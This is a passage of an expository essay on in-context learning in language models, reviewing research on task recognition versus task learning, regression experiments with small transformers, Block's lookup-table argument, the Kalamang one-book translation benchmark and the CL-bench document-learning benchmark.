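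Wei and colleagues came closer to testing a task that models could not recognise from pretraining. They gave models lists of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, labelled "foo" or "bar" according to whether a hidden weighted sum of the numbers passed a threshold. No familiar concept divides the lists this way, so pretraining could not have supplied the rule, and a model has to work it out from the examples. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family scored 19 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the smaller ones scored no more than 9 points above it. This is modest learning, since even the best model made many mistakes.

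Training after pretraining also matters. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. With arbitrary labels, the smallest fine-tuned model did 9.6 points better than its original. With flipped labels, one original PaLM model's score fell to 31%, but no fine-tuned model scored below chance. Fine-tuning made the models better at learning new labels and worse at reversing old ones, so whether they count as able to "learn from a prompt" would depend on the test.

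### The influence of pretraining

Several researchers asked what pretraining contributes. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if the pretraining data is a mixture of many hidden tasks, a model with fixed weights can pick up those tasks efficiently from a prompt. In their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) had presented a similar view, which researchers can test on small models trained on a known number of tasks. But because the proof assumes such a mixture, it provides little evidence about tasks outside it.

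Memory of particular texts may also play a part. The test questions researchers use are public, so a model may have read them during pretraining. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that adding examples to a prompt usually brought out more memorised training data than an instruction alone. Example texts without their labels had the greatest effect. Where examples improved performance, the improvement was very strongly correlated with the amount of memorised material. A model that knows a subject well may both remember more and answer better, so the correlation doesn't prove that memory caused the improvement, but it does make a good few-shot score on a public test weak evidence of learning from the prompt.

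Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured recognition and learning at successive points of pretraining and found that the two abilities compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the model's in-context learning. When they combined two small models adaptively, these outperformed a model more than twice as large. The balance between recognition and learning shifts during a single model's training, so it depends not only on size.

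### Separate parts for recognition and learning

Researchers had mostly inferred the two processes from the models' answers until 2025, when some examined the models' internal workings.

A language model passes text through a series of layers, and most layers contain several attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier in the context to the current position. Each head adds a list of numbers, or vector, to the model's running calculation. Every word fragment that the model can produce also has a vector, and the closer the final result of the calculation points towards it, the more probable the fragment becomes. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, used this to score each head in two ways:

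recognition score = ‖P a‖

learning score = average of a · (w_correct − w_wrong) ÷ ‖P a‖

Here a is the head's output, each w is the vector of a label, and the average is over all the wrong labels. P keeps only the part of the output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. In the film example, a head with a high recognition score pushes the calculation towards "positive" and "negative" and away from irrelevant words such as "Tuesday", while a head with a high learning score pushes it towards the correct one of the two labels.

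Yang and colleagues applied the scores to six models with between 3 and 34 billion weights, using prompts with eight examples. The top 3% of heads for recognition had little overlap with the top 3% for learning. The researchers then disabled heads of each kind, altered the prompts and injected the heads' outputs into other runs, and concluded that the two kinds of head contribute separately. Their ranking also places induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and copy what came after it, mostly with recognition. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average at about the top 20% for recognition but only about the top 50% for learning. Many researchers had previously regarded induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning.

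These findings go beyond the label experiments because they show both processes contributing to the same answer. Still, the name "learning head" is a little too strong. When the labels are correct, a head can favour the right answer because of the examples or because of what the model already knew, and the score alone doesn't show which. The tests with altered prompts are therefore more important than the ranking.

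### When the model has the task ready

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied at what point in a prompt a model has inferred the task. They mainly tested three of Google's Gemma 3 models on 14 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or translating it into French, and found similar results in a second family of models.

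1. They gave the model several questions with answers, followed by one more question.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity at the colon just before the missing answer.
3. They started a new run with a different question and no examples, and overwrote the activity at the same place with the recording.
4. They checked whether the model now did the task.

It usually did, so the recording carried the task from one run to another. Recordings from prompts with more examples, up to 32, worked better on 12 of the 14 tasks. The other two tasks involved counting colours or fruits in a short list. The models themselves improved on these with more examples, but the recordings recovered less than half of that performance, so what the models had gained was not stored in one place.

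Li and colleagues found that a simple program could tell which of the 14 tasks was under way from the model's activity almost anywhere in the prompt. But only activity recorded at certain points, mainly just before an answer, could make a new run perform the task. They had expected that a model might build up its grasp of a task gradually as it read. Their results show that a model can carry information about which task it is doing throughout the prompt, yet assemble what it needs to do the task only when it answers.

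This does not settle whether the models learned the tasks, because opposites and French translations are common on the internet. The usable form of a task that a prompt produced was short-lived even within one context, and its influence weakened when the model moved on to an unrelated part of the work.

### Recognition and learning in the same model

Language models use examples in a prompt both to recognize tasks they already know and to learn new ones, so a few-shot score can reflect either or both. The balance between recognition and learning depends on the task and the model. Recognition is enough for common tasks with their usual labels, and even small models can do it. Learning matters more when the labels are arbitrary or the rule is new, and it is much stronger in large models. The balance in today's best models could be quite different, because most of the measurements come from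 models that developers have since replaced, and the work on attention heads needs access to a model's weights, which companies seldom give for their leading products.

Most of the firm's invoices require recognition, but the model has to learn the rule about tyres. To measure how much it relies on each, the clerk could replace the twelve codes with arbitrary letters, reassign the letters for each trial, and compare the results with and without her thirty examples. If she also made up a few house rules that no other firm would have, a good score on invoices that follow those rules would be hard to explain by recognition.

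## Small transformers trained on a counted number of tasks

Nobody knows how many tasks GPT-3's training data contained, so a task in a prompt may have been less new than it looked. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on tasks they generate themselves, so they know every task in the training data and can test the model on one they left out. Like GPT-3, these models are transformers, neural networks built around attention heads, but they read numbers instead of words and can do only the kind of task they trained on.

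In a common version of the exercise, the model has to work out a hidden linear rule. Suppose a shop sells eight goods and keeps its prices secret. Each example gives the quantities on one bill, x, and the total, y, which the till gets slightly wrong. After a few bills, the model reads a new list of quantities and predicts the total. The rule is

y = w·x + ε

where w is the list of prices and ε is a random error, or noise, with variance σ². Each price list counts as a separate task. In training, the model reads millions of sequences of bills, each with a single price list behind it, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of the predictions. During the test the weights stay fixed, so if the model predicts the sixteenth total better than the first, the improvement is in-context learning.

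### A memoriser and a ridge learner

A model could do well at this exercise by memorising the price lists from training and using the bills to tell which one applies, which is task recognition. Or it could work out the prices from the bills, which is task learning. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the best possible predictions under each approach. To see how they differ, suppose a shop sells one good, training contained only the rules y = x and y = 2x, and the noise variance is 0.25.

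A memoriser assumes that the slope is one of those in training. For each trained slope wᵢ, it adds up the squared errors Eᵢ which that slope would have made on the examples. It then averages the slopes, giving much less weight to those with large errors:

ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) ÷ Σ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

A ridge learner, named after the statistical method of ridge regression, assumes only that the slope comes from a bell curve centred on zero, here with a variance of 1. It looks for the slope w that minimises Σ(y − wx)² + σ²w², where the last term is a penalty for moving away from zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

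ŵ = Σxy ÷ (Σx² + σ²)

Now give both of them ten identical examples, either (1, 2) or (1, 3).

| Ten examples of | Squared error of y = x | Squared error of y = 2x | Memoriser's slope | Ridge learner's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 × 1² = 10 | 0 | 2.00 | 20 ÷ 10.25 = 1.95 |
| (1, 3) | 10 × 2² = 40 | 10 × 1² = 10 | 2.00 | 30 ÷ 10.25 = 2.93 |

With (1, 2), the memoriser gives y = x a weight of exp(−10/0.5), or e⁻²⁰, relative to y = 2x. This is about two parts in a billion, so its estimate is 2.00. With (1, 3), both trained slopes fit badly, but y = x fits so much worse that its relative weight is only e⁻⁶⁰. The estimate is again 2.00, even though all ten examples lie on a slope of 3, because the memoriser gives weight only to slopes it was trained on.

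On the trained task, the two methods differ by 0.05, which an observer would hardly notice. Only the untrained task tells them apart.

The memoriser looks like the faster learner on tasks from its training. After the single example (1, 2), it estimates 1.88, while the ridge learner estimates 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.60. A test of learning speed would therefore rank the memoriser higher on such a task. Definitions that require efficient learning, such as ARC Prize's, can lead to this mistake unless testers know what the training contained.

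### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on sets of price lists, ranging from a handful of lists to about a million. Each list had eight prices, and each sequence had up to 16 bills. In the main comparison, every model trained on 128 million sequences, so only the number of different lists varied. They compared each model's predictions with those of the two formulas, on both the training lists and new ones.

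Up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, predicting as well as possible on the price lists it was trained on and poorly on new ones. As tasks were added, its predictions approached the ridge learner's much faster than the memoriser's did. To find where the change became decisive, Raventós and colleagues gave the models more sequences for each task without adding tasks. The extra sequences made the model more like the memoriser below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and more like the ridge learner above it, on new price lists as well as old.

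The result is surprising because training scores the model only on the trained tasks, where nothing can beat the memoriser, so a transformer that behaves like the ridge learner does slightly worse than it could on the training objective. One possible explanation is that the model has memorised thousands of price lists only approximately. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each list in the memoriser with a cloud of similar ones, and the transformer still did better than this modified memoriser on new tasks. They also tried price lists midway between two trained ones. With 32 trained tasks, the transformer did no better on these lists than the memoriser, and with 32,768 it matched the ridge learner.

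Kriuk objected that sufficiently broad pretraining might let a system simulate learning. In this experiment, however, the narrowly trained models simulated learning, while training on many tasks enabled models to do tasks they had not been shown.

The threshold varies between setups. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. It rose roughly in proportion to the number of prices, doubling as that number went from 8 to 16 and again from 16 to 32, although the space of possible price lists grows exponentially. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them, so nobody can check whether a language model is above or below its threshold.

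### New regions and new kinds of rule

The untrained tasks in that experiment came from the same distribution as the trained ones, so a new price list lay among thousands that the model had seen. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. They treated each task as an arrow of fixed length in ten dimensions and trained models only on arrows within a certain angle of a chosen direction. An angle of 180° would include every arrow.

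Models trained on regions smaller than about 120° did well only within those regions. Models trained on larger regions did about equally well in every direction, even almost directly opposite the region's centre. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°. In ten dimensions, most directions are roughly at right angles to the region's centre, so a region of 120° contains about 94% of all directions and one of 135° contains more than 99%.

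The models had therefore trained on nearly the full range of tasks before they could do the rest perfectly. However, Goddard and colleagues saw some success outside the trained region when that region was 45° or larger, and a 45° region contains less than 1% of directions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) supports the broader finding by proving that varied training can let a model generalise to regions it could not have encountered in training.

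All these rules are still linear. A ridge learner can learn any slope, but it fails when the rule is not linear. Given the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on the curve y = x², the ridge formula above fits a slope of 36 ÷ 14.25 = 2.53 and predicts about 10 for x = 4, but the correct answer is 16.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) looked for the same kind of limit in transformers by training them on more than one family of rules. One model trained on straight lines and on waves. Given a few points from either, it continued the pattern almost as well as if it had trained on only the right family. But its predictions were erratic when the points came from a line and a wave added together and both contributed substantially. The model had trained on lines and waves separately, and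 their sum is a common pattern, seen for example in the seasonal sales of a growing firm.

Rare rules gave a similar result. The waves in training had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 in a billion examples would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled fairly uncommon frequencies but failed at the extremes. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the pretraining data covers than on a general ability to learn. Their results show that a model can learn rules within a family it was trained on and still fail on rules just outside it. But they trained models with at most 9.5 million weights on no more than two families of rules at a time, so the results don't show how a language model trained on thousands of families would behave.

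### Models that generalise and then memorise

More training can also remove the ability. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studied the same regression exercise with kernel machines. These machines predict by comparing a new input with stored training examples, and they are simple enough to analyse mathematically. They went through three phases as the training data grew.

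1. They predicted from the average of the training tasks, whatever the examples showed.
2. They worked out the task from the examples, including tasks they had not trained on.
3. They drifted back towards the nearest training task, until they had become memorisers.

In the two-slope example, a model following this course would answer 1.5 at first, then something close to 3 when the examples were (1, 3), and finally 2. Its score on the trained tasks would improve throughout.

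Turnbull and Simon explain the order by splitting the memoriser's formula into simple and complicated parts. The simple parts depend on the average and spread of the training tasks, and the complicated parts depend on finer details of where each task lies. Kernel machines learn the simple parts first, and those parts alone come close to the ridge learner's formula. On this account, a model generalises when it has learned the simple parts but not yet the complicated ones.

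Turnbull and Simon also conclude that the variety of a set of training tasks depends on how the tasks are arranged, not how many there are. In three dimensions, they trained a simple network on just four tasks, chosen so that they averaged to zero and spread equally in every direction. It did almost perfectly on new tasks and had not begun to memorise after a billion training samples. They then trained transformers on 256 tasks. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers came close to the ridge learner and later memorised. When the researchers removed some of the finer irregularities from the tasks, memorising began later or did not begin during the run.

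Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found the same rise and fall in a different exercise, where each task is a set of probabilities for which of ten symbols comes next, given the current one. They identified two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Below the lower threshold, their transformer memorised the tasks. Between the two, it generalised for a time and then memorised. Above the upper threshold, it kept generalising, apparently because it had no room to store so many tasks. They traced memorising and generalising to separate circuits, whereas Turnbull and Simon get the same pattern from machines that form no circuits.

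Researchers also disagree about what pushes a model away from memorising. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) attributes the change to having less data for each task as the number of tasks grows. Raventós and colleagues found that, above their threshold, more data for each task made the model generalise better, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The set-ups differ, and neither result settles what happens in the other set-up.

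One saved version of a model may be able to learn new tasks while a later one cannot, which is awkward for a task-transfer definition. An engineer who watched only the training score would see steady improvement and miss the loss of this ability.

### How a network with fixed weights can learn

Activations, the temporary numbers a network computes from its context, can do during the test what weight changes do during training, though some people would refuse to call this learning because the weights stay fixed. The ridge learner, for example, uses a fixed formula and updates only two running totals, Σx² and Σxy. After ten examples of (1, 3), the totals are 10 and 30, and the formula gives a slope of 2.93. Turing had made much the same point about a machine whose permanent rules govern others that hold only for a time.

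Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe how training across many tasks can give a network a memory that keeps only the summary of past examples it needs for its next prediction. The network then behaves almost as if it were doing Bayesian inference, starting with a probability for each possible task and revising these probabilities as evidence arrives. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on prediction and gambling tasks. They found that the trained systems matched ideal Bayesian ones in behaviour and, approximately, in the structure of their computation.

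*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* applies the idea to text. A document usually keeps to one subject, so a model has to infer that subject to predict the next words well. Given a prompt of examples, the model infers the concept they share in the same way. Two kinds of network trained on artificial data built on this principle showed in-context learning, along with some oddities of real language models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples.

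Other researchers have looked for the specific algorithm that such transformers use. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) presents evidence that transformers made only of attention layers and trained on simple regression make the same kind of step-by-step corrections that engineers use to train networks. Given ten examples of (1, 3), such a procedure might start from a slope of 0 and halve the error at each step, giving 1.5, 2.25, 2.63 and so on towards 3. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a faster method that also uses the curvature of the error. With only one slope to find, such a method could reach 3 in a single step.

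A transformer's prior matters more here than its algorithm. The memoriser and the ridge learner both do Bayesian inference, but the memoriser's prior gives every slope except 1 and 2 a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, while the ridge learner's prior gives every slope some chance. Calling in-context learning Bayesian therefore does not settle whether it is recognition or learning. *Nested Learning* uses the term "in-context learning" more broadly, applying it to pretraining itself, with all the training data as the context. Even with that usage, someone still has to specify whether a task was in the training data or only in the prompt.

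### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the extreme case of coverage as part of an argument against the view that intelligence is purely a matter of behaviour. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length. Their machine takes what the judge has typed so far, finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way, and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person for the whole test just by looking up its replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even if only one of them were intelligent. He called this doctrine psychologism.

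Block makes a related point elsewhere, that the same motions might be a throw if they had one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants if they had another. In the regression exercise, an estimate of 2 after ten examples of (1, 2) is ambiguous in the same way, since it may come from a list or a calculation.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, a good enough behavioural test could reveal the lack of intelligence without anyone examining the machine's internals.

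Nobody could build the table. If each line of a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, a 100-line conversation would have 10¹⁰⁰ versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block needed the machine only to be conceivable, but its size matters when we ask what a real system's success shows.

### Tasks that do not exist yet

Someone who thinks that only function matters could answer Kriuk that a machine able to do everything a person can learn to do would lack nothing. It makes no difference to an employer whether the machine learned the work last week or had it stored all along. The regression exercise gives this reply some support, since enough coverage of a closed set of tasks does everything that learning does. A memoriser that had stored every slope from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.01 would estimate 3.00 after ten examples of (1, 3), slightly better than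 the ridge learner's 2.93.

But the set of human tasks keeps growing. People will invent board games next year, and the firm may introduce an invoice code for something nobody sells today. If a machine covered only today's tasks, its engineers would then have to train it again.

A defender of coverage can reply that the list should hold responses to every possible set of instructions, as Block's table does. It would then contain the right moves for a game before anyone had invented the game. This is logically possible for any task that people can explain within a fixed length of text. So we can't use tasks that don't exist yet to prove that a complete table's behaviour would lack anything.

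A real machine cannot succeed by storing every answer in advance. A table of slopes at intervals of 0.01 needs 1,001 entries for one price, but about 10²⁴ for eight. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained handled new lists of eight prices after training on tens of thousands of lists. A system of ordinary size that does well on a wide range of tasks invented after its training must therefore be working out at least part of each answer from the information it is given. Good performance on such tasks is evidence about how the system reaches its answers, and testers can rely on it without first settling Block's dispute.

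The strength of the evidence depends on how the task is new. A new price list, a new region of price lists and a new kind of rule are increasingly demanding tests, and a model can pass one and fail the next. Goddard and colleagues note that no training data, however large and varied, will contain every task. The firm's rule about tyres is new in content but ordinary in kind, because bookkeeping has many similar exceptions. A model that follows it has picked up a fact that was not in its training data, but it might still fail at work with unfamiliar kinds of rules.

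## Kalamang: a language taught from one grammar book

Kalamang is an endangered language with about 200 speakers, on the largest of the Karas Islands off western New Guinea. The linguist Eline Visser published its first grammar in 2022, and there is very little other Kalamang on the internet. Kalamang can therefore be used to test full-sized language models in the way new price lists were used to test small transformers, since people can learn it but pretraining can hardly have covered it. A model may use task recognition to identify a request for translation, but it can't get the Kalamang word for "fish" that way.

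### A linguist and a language model read the same book

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues turned Visser's grammar into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compressing long documents for language models, a model receives the grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. The model then has to translate new sentences between English and Kalamang.

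Translations are usually scored with chrF, which ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a correct one. Even a very bad translation scores above zero, because some sequences match by chance and names are copied unchanged. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the early results for translation from English into Kalamang and adds new ones for GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model.

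| Translator | Material | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grammar only | 44.7 |
| Best model of Tanzer and colleagues | As much as its context could hold | 45.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Sentence pairs only | 56.7 |
| Human linguist | The benchmark's materials | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grammar and sentence pairs | 58.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The benchmark's materials, with the whole book | 59.1 |

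The models that Tanzer and colleagues used could not process the whole book at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, had a context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and it scored slightly higher than the linguist when given the entire grammar. All these models are now old, so their scores, which date from 2023 to 2025, are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

Gemini led the linguist by 2.1 points, which is too small to mean much. Shaw and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 3 points for GPT-4.1's best result. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, raise further problems with the comparison. Each direction had only 50 test sentences, most of them short and easy. The linguist could learn from the test sentences while working through them. Google also asked the linguist, who was not fluent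 in Kalamang, to rate both the model's translations and their own.

Even so, GPT-4.1's score rose from 17.4 to 58.2 when it received the materials. It's hard to see how pretraining could account for that increase, so the model got something new from its context.

### Explanations and examples

A grammar book explains rules and illustrates them with translated sentences. One of Visser's examples begins *bal se sor=at na*, roughly "dog already fish eat". A reader could learn that the object comes before the verb and takes the ending *-at* either from the explanations or from enough examples. Aycock and colleagues wanted to know which kind of material had helped the models, so they separated the explanations from the examples and gave the parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model in Google's test. They scored it with chrF++, a stricter version of chrF that also accounts for words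 and their order, so the two sets of scores are not interchangeable.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated sentences and phrases | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's sentences, tidied and with word-by-word analysis | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
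| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few sentences chosen for each word of the test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Tidied sentences, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The translated material makes up less than a fifth of the book, but the model translated into English slightly better with this material alone than with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues attribute that difference to vocabulary. They compared each prompt's score with the share of the test sentences' distinct words that appeared in the prompt, and found a close linear relationship in both translation directions. The explanations mention Kalamang words in passing, so they would raise the score a little even if the model learned no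 grammar from them. There were too few prompts to rule out a small contribution from the rules themselves.

Gemini did more than look words up. A program that replaced each word with its nearest match in the dictionary scored 18.9 into Kalamang and 18.2 into English, about ten points below Gemini's scores with the word list alone. But Gemini had already learned how to form English sentences and what people tend to say about dogs and fish, which may explain part of the difference.

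The best short prompts contained five retrieved sentences for each word of the sentence to be translated. They averaged 800 words and, for translation into Kalamang, scored 4.5 points higher than the whole book. Software searched the collection and picked the relevant examples, work that the linguist had to do alone. Anyone who credits the model with learning from 800 words should also count the search program as part of the system.

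Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model from Meta on the book's sentences. After about an hour of training on one graphics chip, it scored 34.2 into Kalamang, nearly the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, clearly worse than Gemini. Later papers, including *SIEVE* (2026) and *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), have used the benchmark to test ways of writing a document into a model's weights.

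Translation may be a poor use for a grammar, so Aycock and colleagues tried a task closer to the book's purpose: labeling each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or grammatical role. Gemini got 21.0% of the parts right with the book's explanations, 40.1% with the whole book and 45.4% with the translated examples. Adding a systematic list of grammatical features, such as word order, to the examples raised the score to 46.1%. Explicit grammar could therefore help a little in that form, although the list, at about 68,400 words, was not much shorter than the book's explanations. For languages that Gemini already partly knew, a grammar could even lower its translation scores. Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani, a language of Paraguay, with no materials and 22.2 with a whole grammar book.

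Shaw and colleagues have some evidence that people are no better than language models at learning from explanations. They worked with Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak in central Africa, and scanned a printed grammar that nobody had digitised before. GPT-4.1 and a linguist who had no significant knowledge of Kanuri each translated 102 sentences. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 on chrF with a dictionary and the grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the sentences from the grammar. The linguist, who had the dictionary and the full grammar, scored 19.3. When native speakers translated the results back into English and a reader compared their meaning with the originals, the linguist again did about as well as the model.

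So a descriptive grammar may be hard for anyone to translate from. But this was only one linguist, and he never tried the task without the explanations, so nobody knows how much they helped him. The Kanuri scores are also far below the Kalamang ones, on sentences that were longer and more natural than the examples linguists put in grammars. This makes the "better than human" result of 2024 look less like knowing a language.

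### Practising on other languages

The ability to learn from a book may improve with training. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on eleven languages and dialects, but not on Kalamang. For every prompt, software selected a few dictionary entries for each word, up to five similar sentences with translations and, where available, two passages from a grammar.

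They compared two ways of training. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct translation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote several translations of its own, and the training program scored each by chrF and computed

A = (r − μ) ÷ σ

where r is the score of one translation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. If four attempts scored 20, 30, 30 and 40, the mean would be 30 and the standard deviation about 7.1, so the best attempt would get +1.4 and the worst −1.4. The program then made the model more likely to write translations like the best one and less likely to write ones like the worst.

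Fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning on the languages in the training data, but worse on new ones. Across Kalamang and four other unfamiliar languages, one of the models averaged 18 before training, 27 after reinforcement learning and 9 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made it worse at using materials for a language it had not practised. As with the memoriser and the ridge learner, the version that did best on the trained tasks did worst on new ones.

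For Kalamang alone, the same model's score rose from 25.6 to 34.6. One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." With the materials, the model trained by reinforcement learning translated it as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold." Without the materials, the translation was "Rustam sees and hears the sound." The model is small, with about 4 billion weights, and its score remains far below Gemini's 59.1.

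Šnajdr and colleagues then trained new versions, each without one kind of material. From English into Kalamang, the score fell from 34.6 to 33.2 without grammar passages, to 27.3 without example sentences and to 26.3 without the dictionary. With no materials, it was 17.0. The dictionary and example sentences helped a great deal and the grammar passages hardly at all, which is the same pattern Aycock and colleagues had found two years earlier with a different kind of training.

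### Invented laws and manuals

Kalamang becomes a weaker test every year, because Visser's grammar is online and later models may have read it. In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University published CL-bench, a benchmark designed to avoid this problem by using knowledge that is new or hard to find. They asked specialists to write 500 documents or sets of documents in three ways.

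- They invented material, such as the legal system of a country that does not exist, complete with precedents, or a programming language with its own syntax.
- They altered real material, for instance by changing a historical event or a mathematical definition. A model that falls back on what it learned in pretraining will then get the answer wrong.
- They used obscure or very recent material, such as the manual for a new product.

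The specialists also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on these documents. They spent about 20 hours on each document and its tasks. To check that the documents were needed, Dou and colleagues gave a model the tasks without the documents, and it solved fewer than 1% of them.

Ten models then tried the tasks with the documents in their contexts. The second column of scores covers the hardest of four categories, in which a model has to find a law in experimental data or work out how a simulated environment behaves.

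| Model | All tasks | Finding laws and simulating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 12.6% |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 8.0% |

The average over all tasks was 17.2%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures describe the start of 2026.

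They also make the models look worse than they were, because a solution counts only if it meets every criterion, and each task has 16.6 criteria on average. If a model met each of 17 criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve about 24% of the tasks (0.92¹⁷), which is GPT-5.1's score. Real criteria are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a model can evidently take in most of a document and still fail three tasks in four. An expert who had just read an unfamiliar manual might also miss one requirement in seventeen.

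In one such failure, the document was a manual for software that controls delivery drones. A user wanted an urgent delivery of dangerous goods in gusty wind and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the command did not exist and refused to use it. But its safe plan left out the command that requests permission to enter the airspace, and it did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria.

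Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, and some had more than one. Each model ignored something in the document in more than half of its failures and misused something in it in at least 60%. Formatting errors, which often have little to do with learning, appeared in a third or more. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks on applying laws and regulations, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those on unfamiliar mathematical systems.

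Most of the concepts in an invented legal system are familiar, even though its facts are new. A model that has read thousands of court judgments knows what a precedent is and how a judge might distinguish one case from another. Dou and colleagues likewise write that the knowledge in their tasks is new and that the model supplies the reasoning. Kalamang also has nouns, verbs and endings, which are familiar to anyone who has read about other languages. Neither benchmark shows whether a model can learn from its context when the concepts are new to it.

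### A textbook without its subject

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a language model can't learn an unfamiliar field from textbooks in its context. He imagines a model whose training data contains no linear algebra, nor anything that depends on it. Someone puts one or more linear algebra textbooks into its context and asks hard questions that the textbooks don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long its context and however much it wrote down while working.

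His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line, so a reader needs to know what a matrix does to a vector to understand the definition. A student who reads the chapter on matrices and practises for a few weeks has a changed brain by the time they reach the chapter on eigenvectors, while the language model still has the same weights it had on the first page.

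The objection rests on how a language model computes. It produces text one token at a time, and for each token it makes a forward pass, a single calculation that goes through all its layers in order. Each layer builds on the results of the layers below it. Earlier layers cannot use the results of later layers, either from the same pass or from the previous token's pass.

Suppose that in an invented system of weights, a wug weighs 5 grams, a dax weighs as much as three wugs, and a blick weighs as much as two daxes. Suppose each layer of a model can work out only one definition. The first layer computes that a dax weighs 15 grams, and the second that a blick weighs 30. If the system had a hundred units, each defined by the one before, a model with sixty layers would run out of layers before it reached the last unit. Byrnes thinks that linear algebra also builds each concept on the one before,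 and that each step is much harder to work out than a multiplication.

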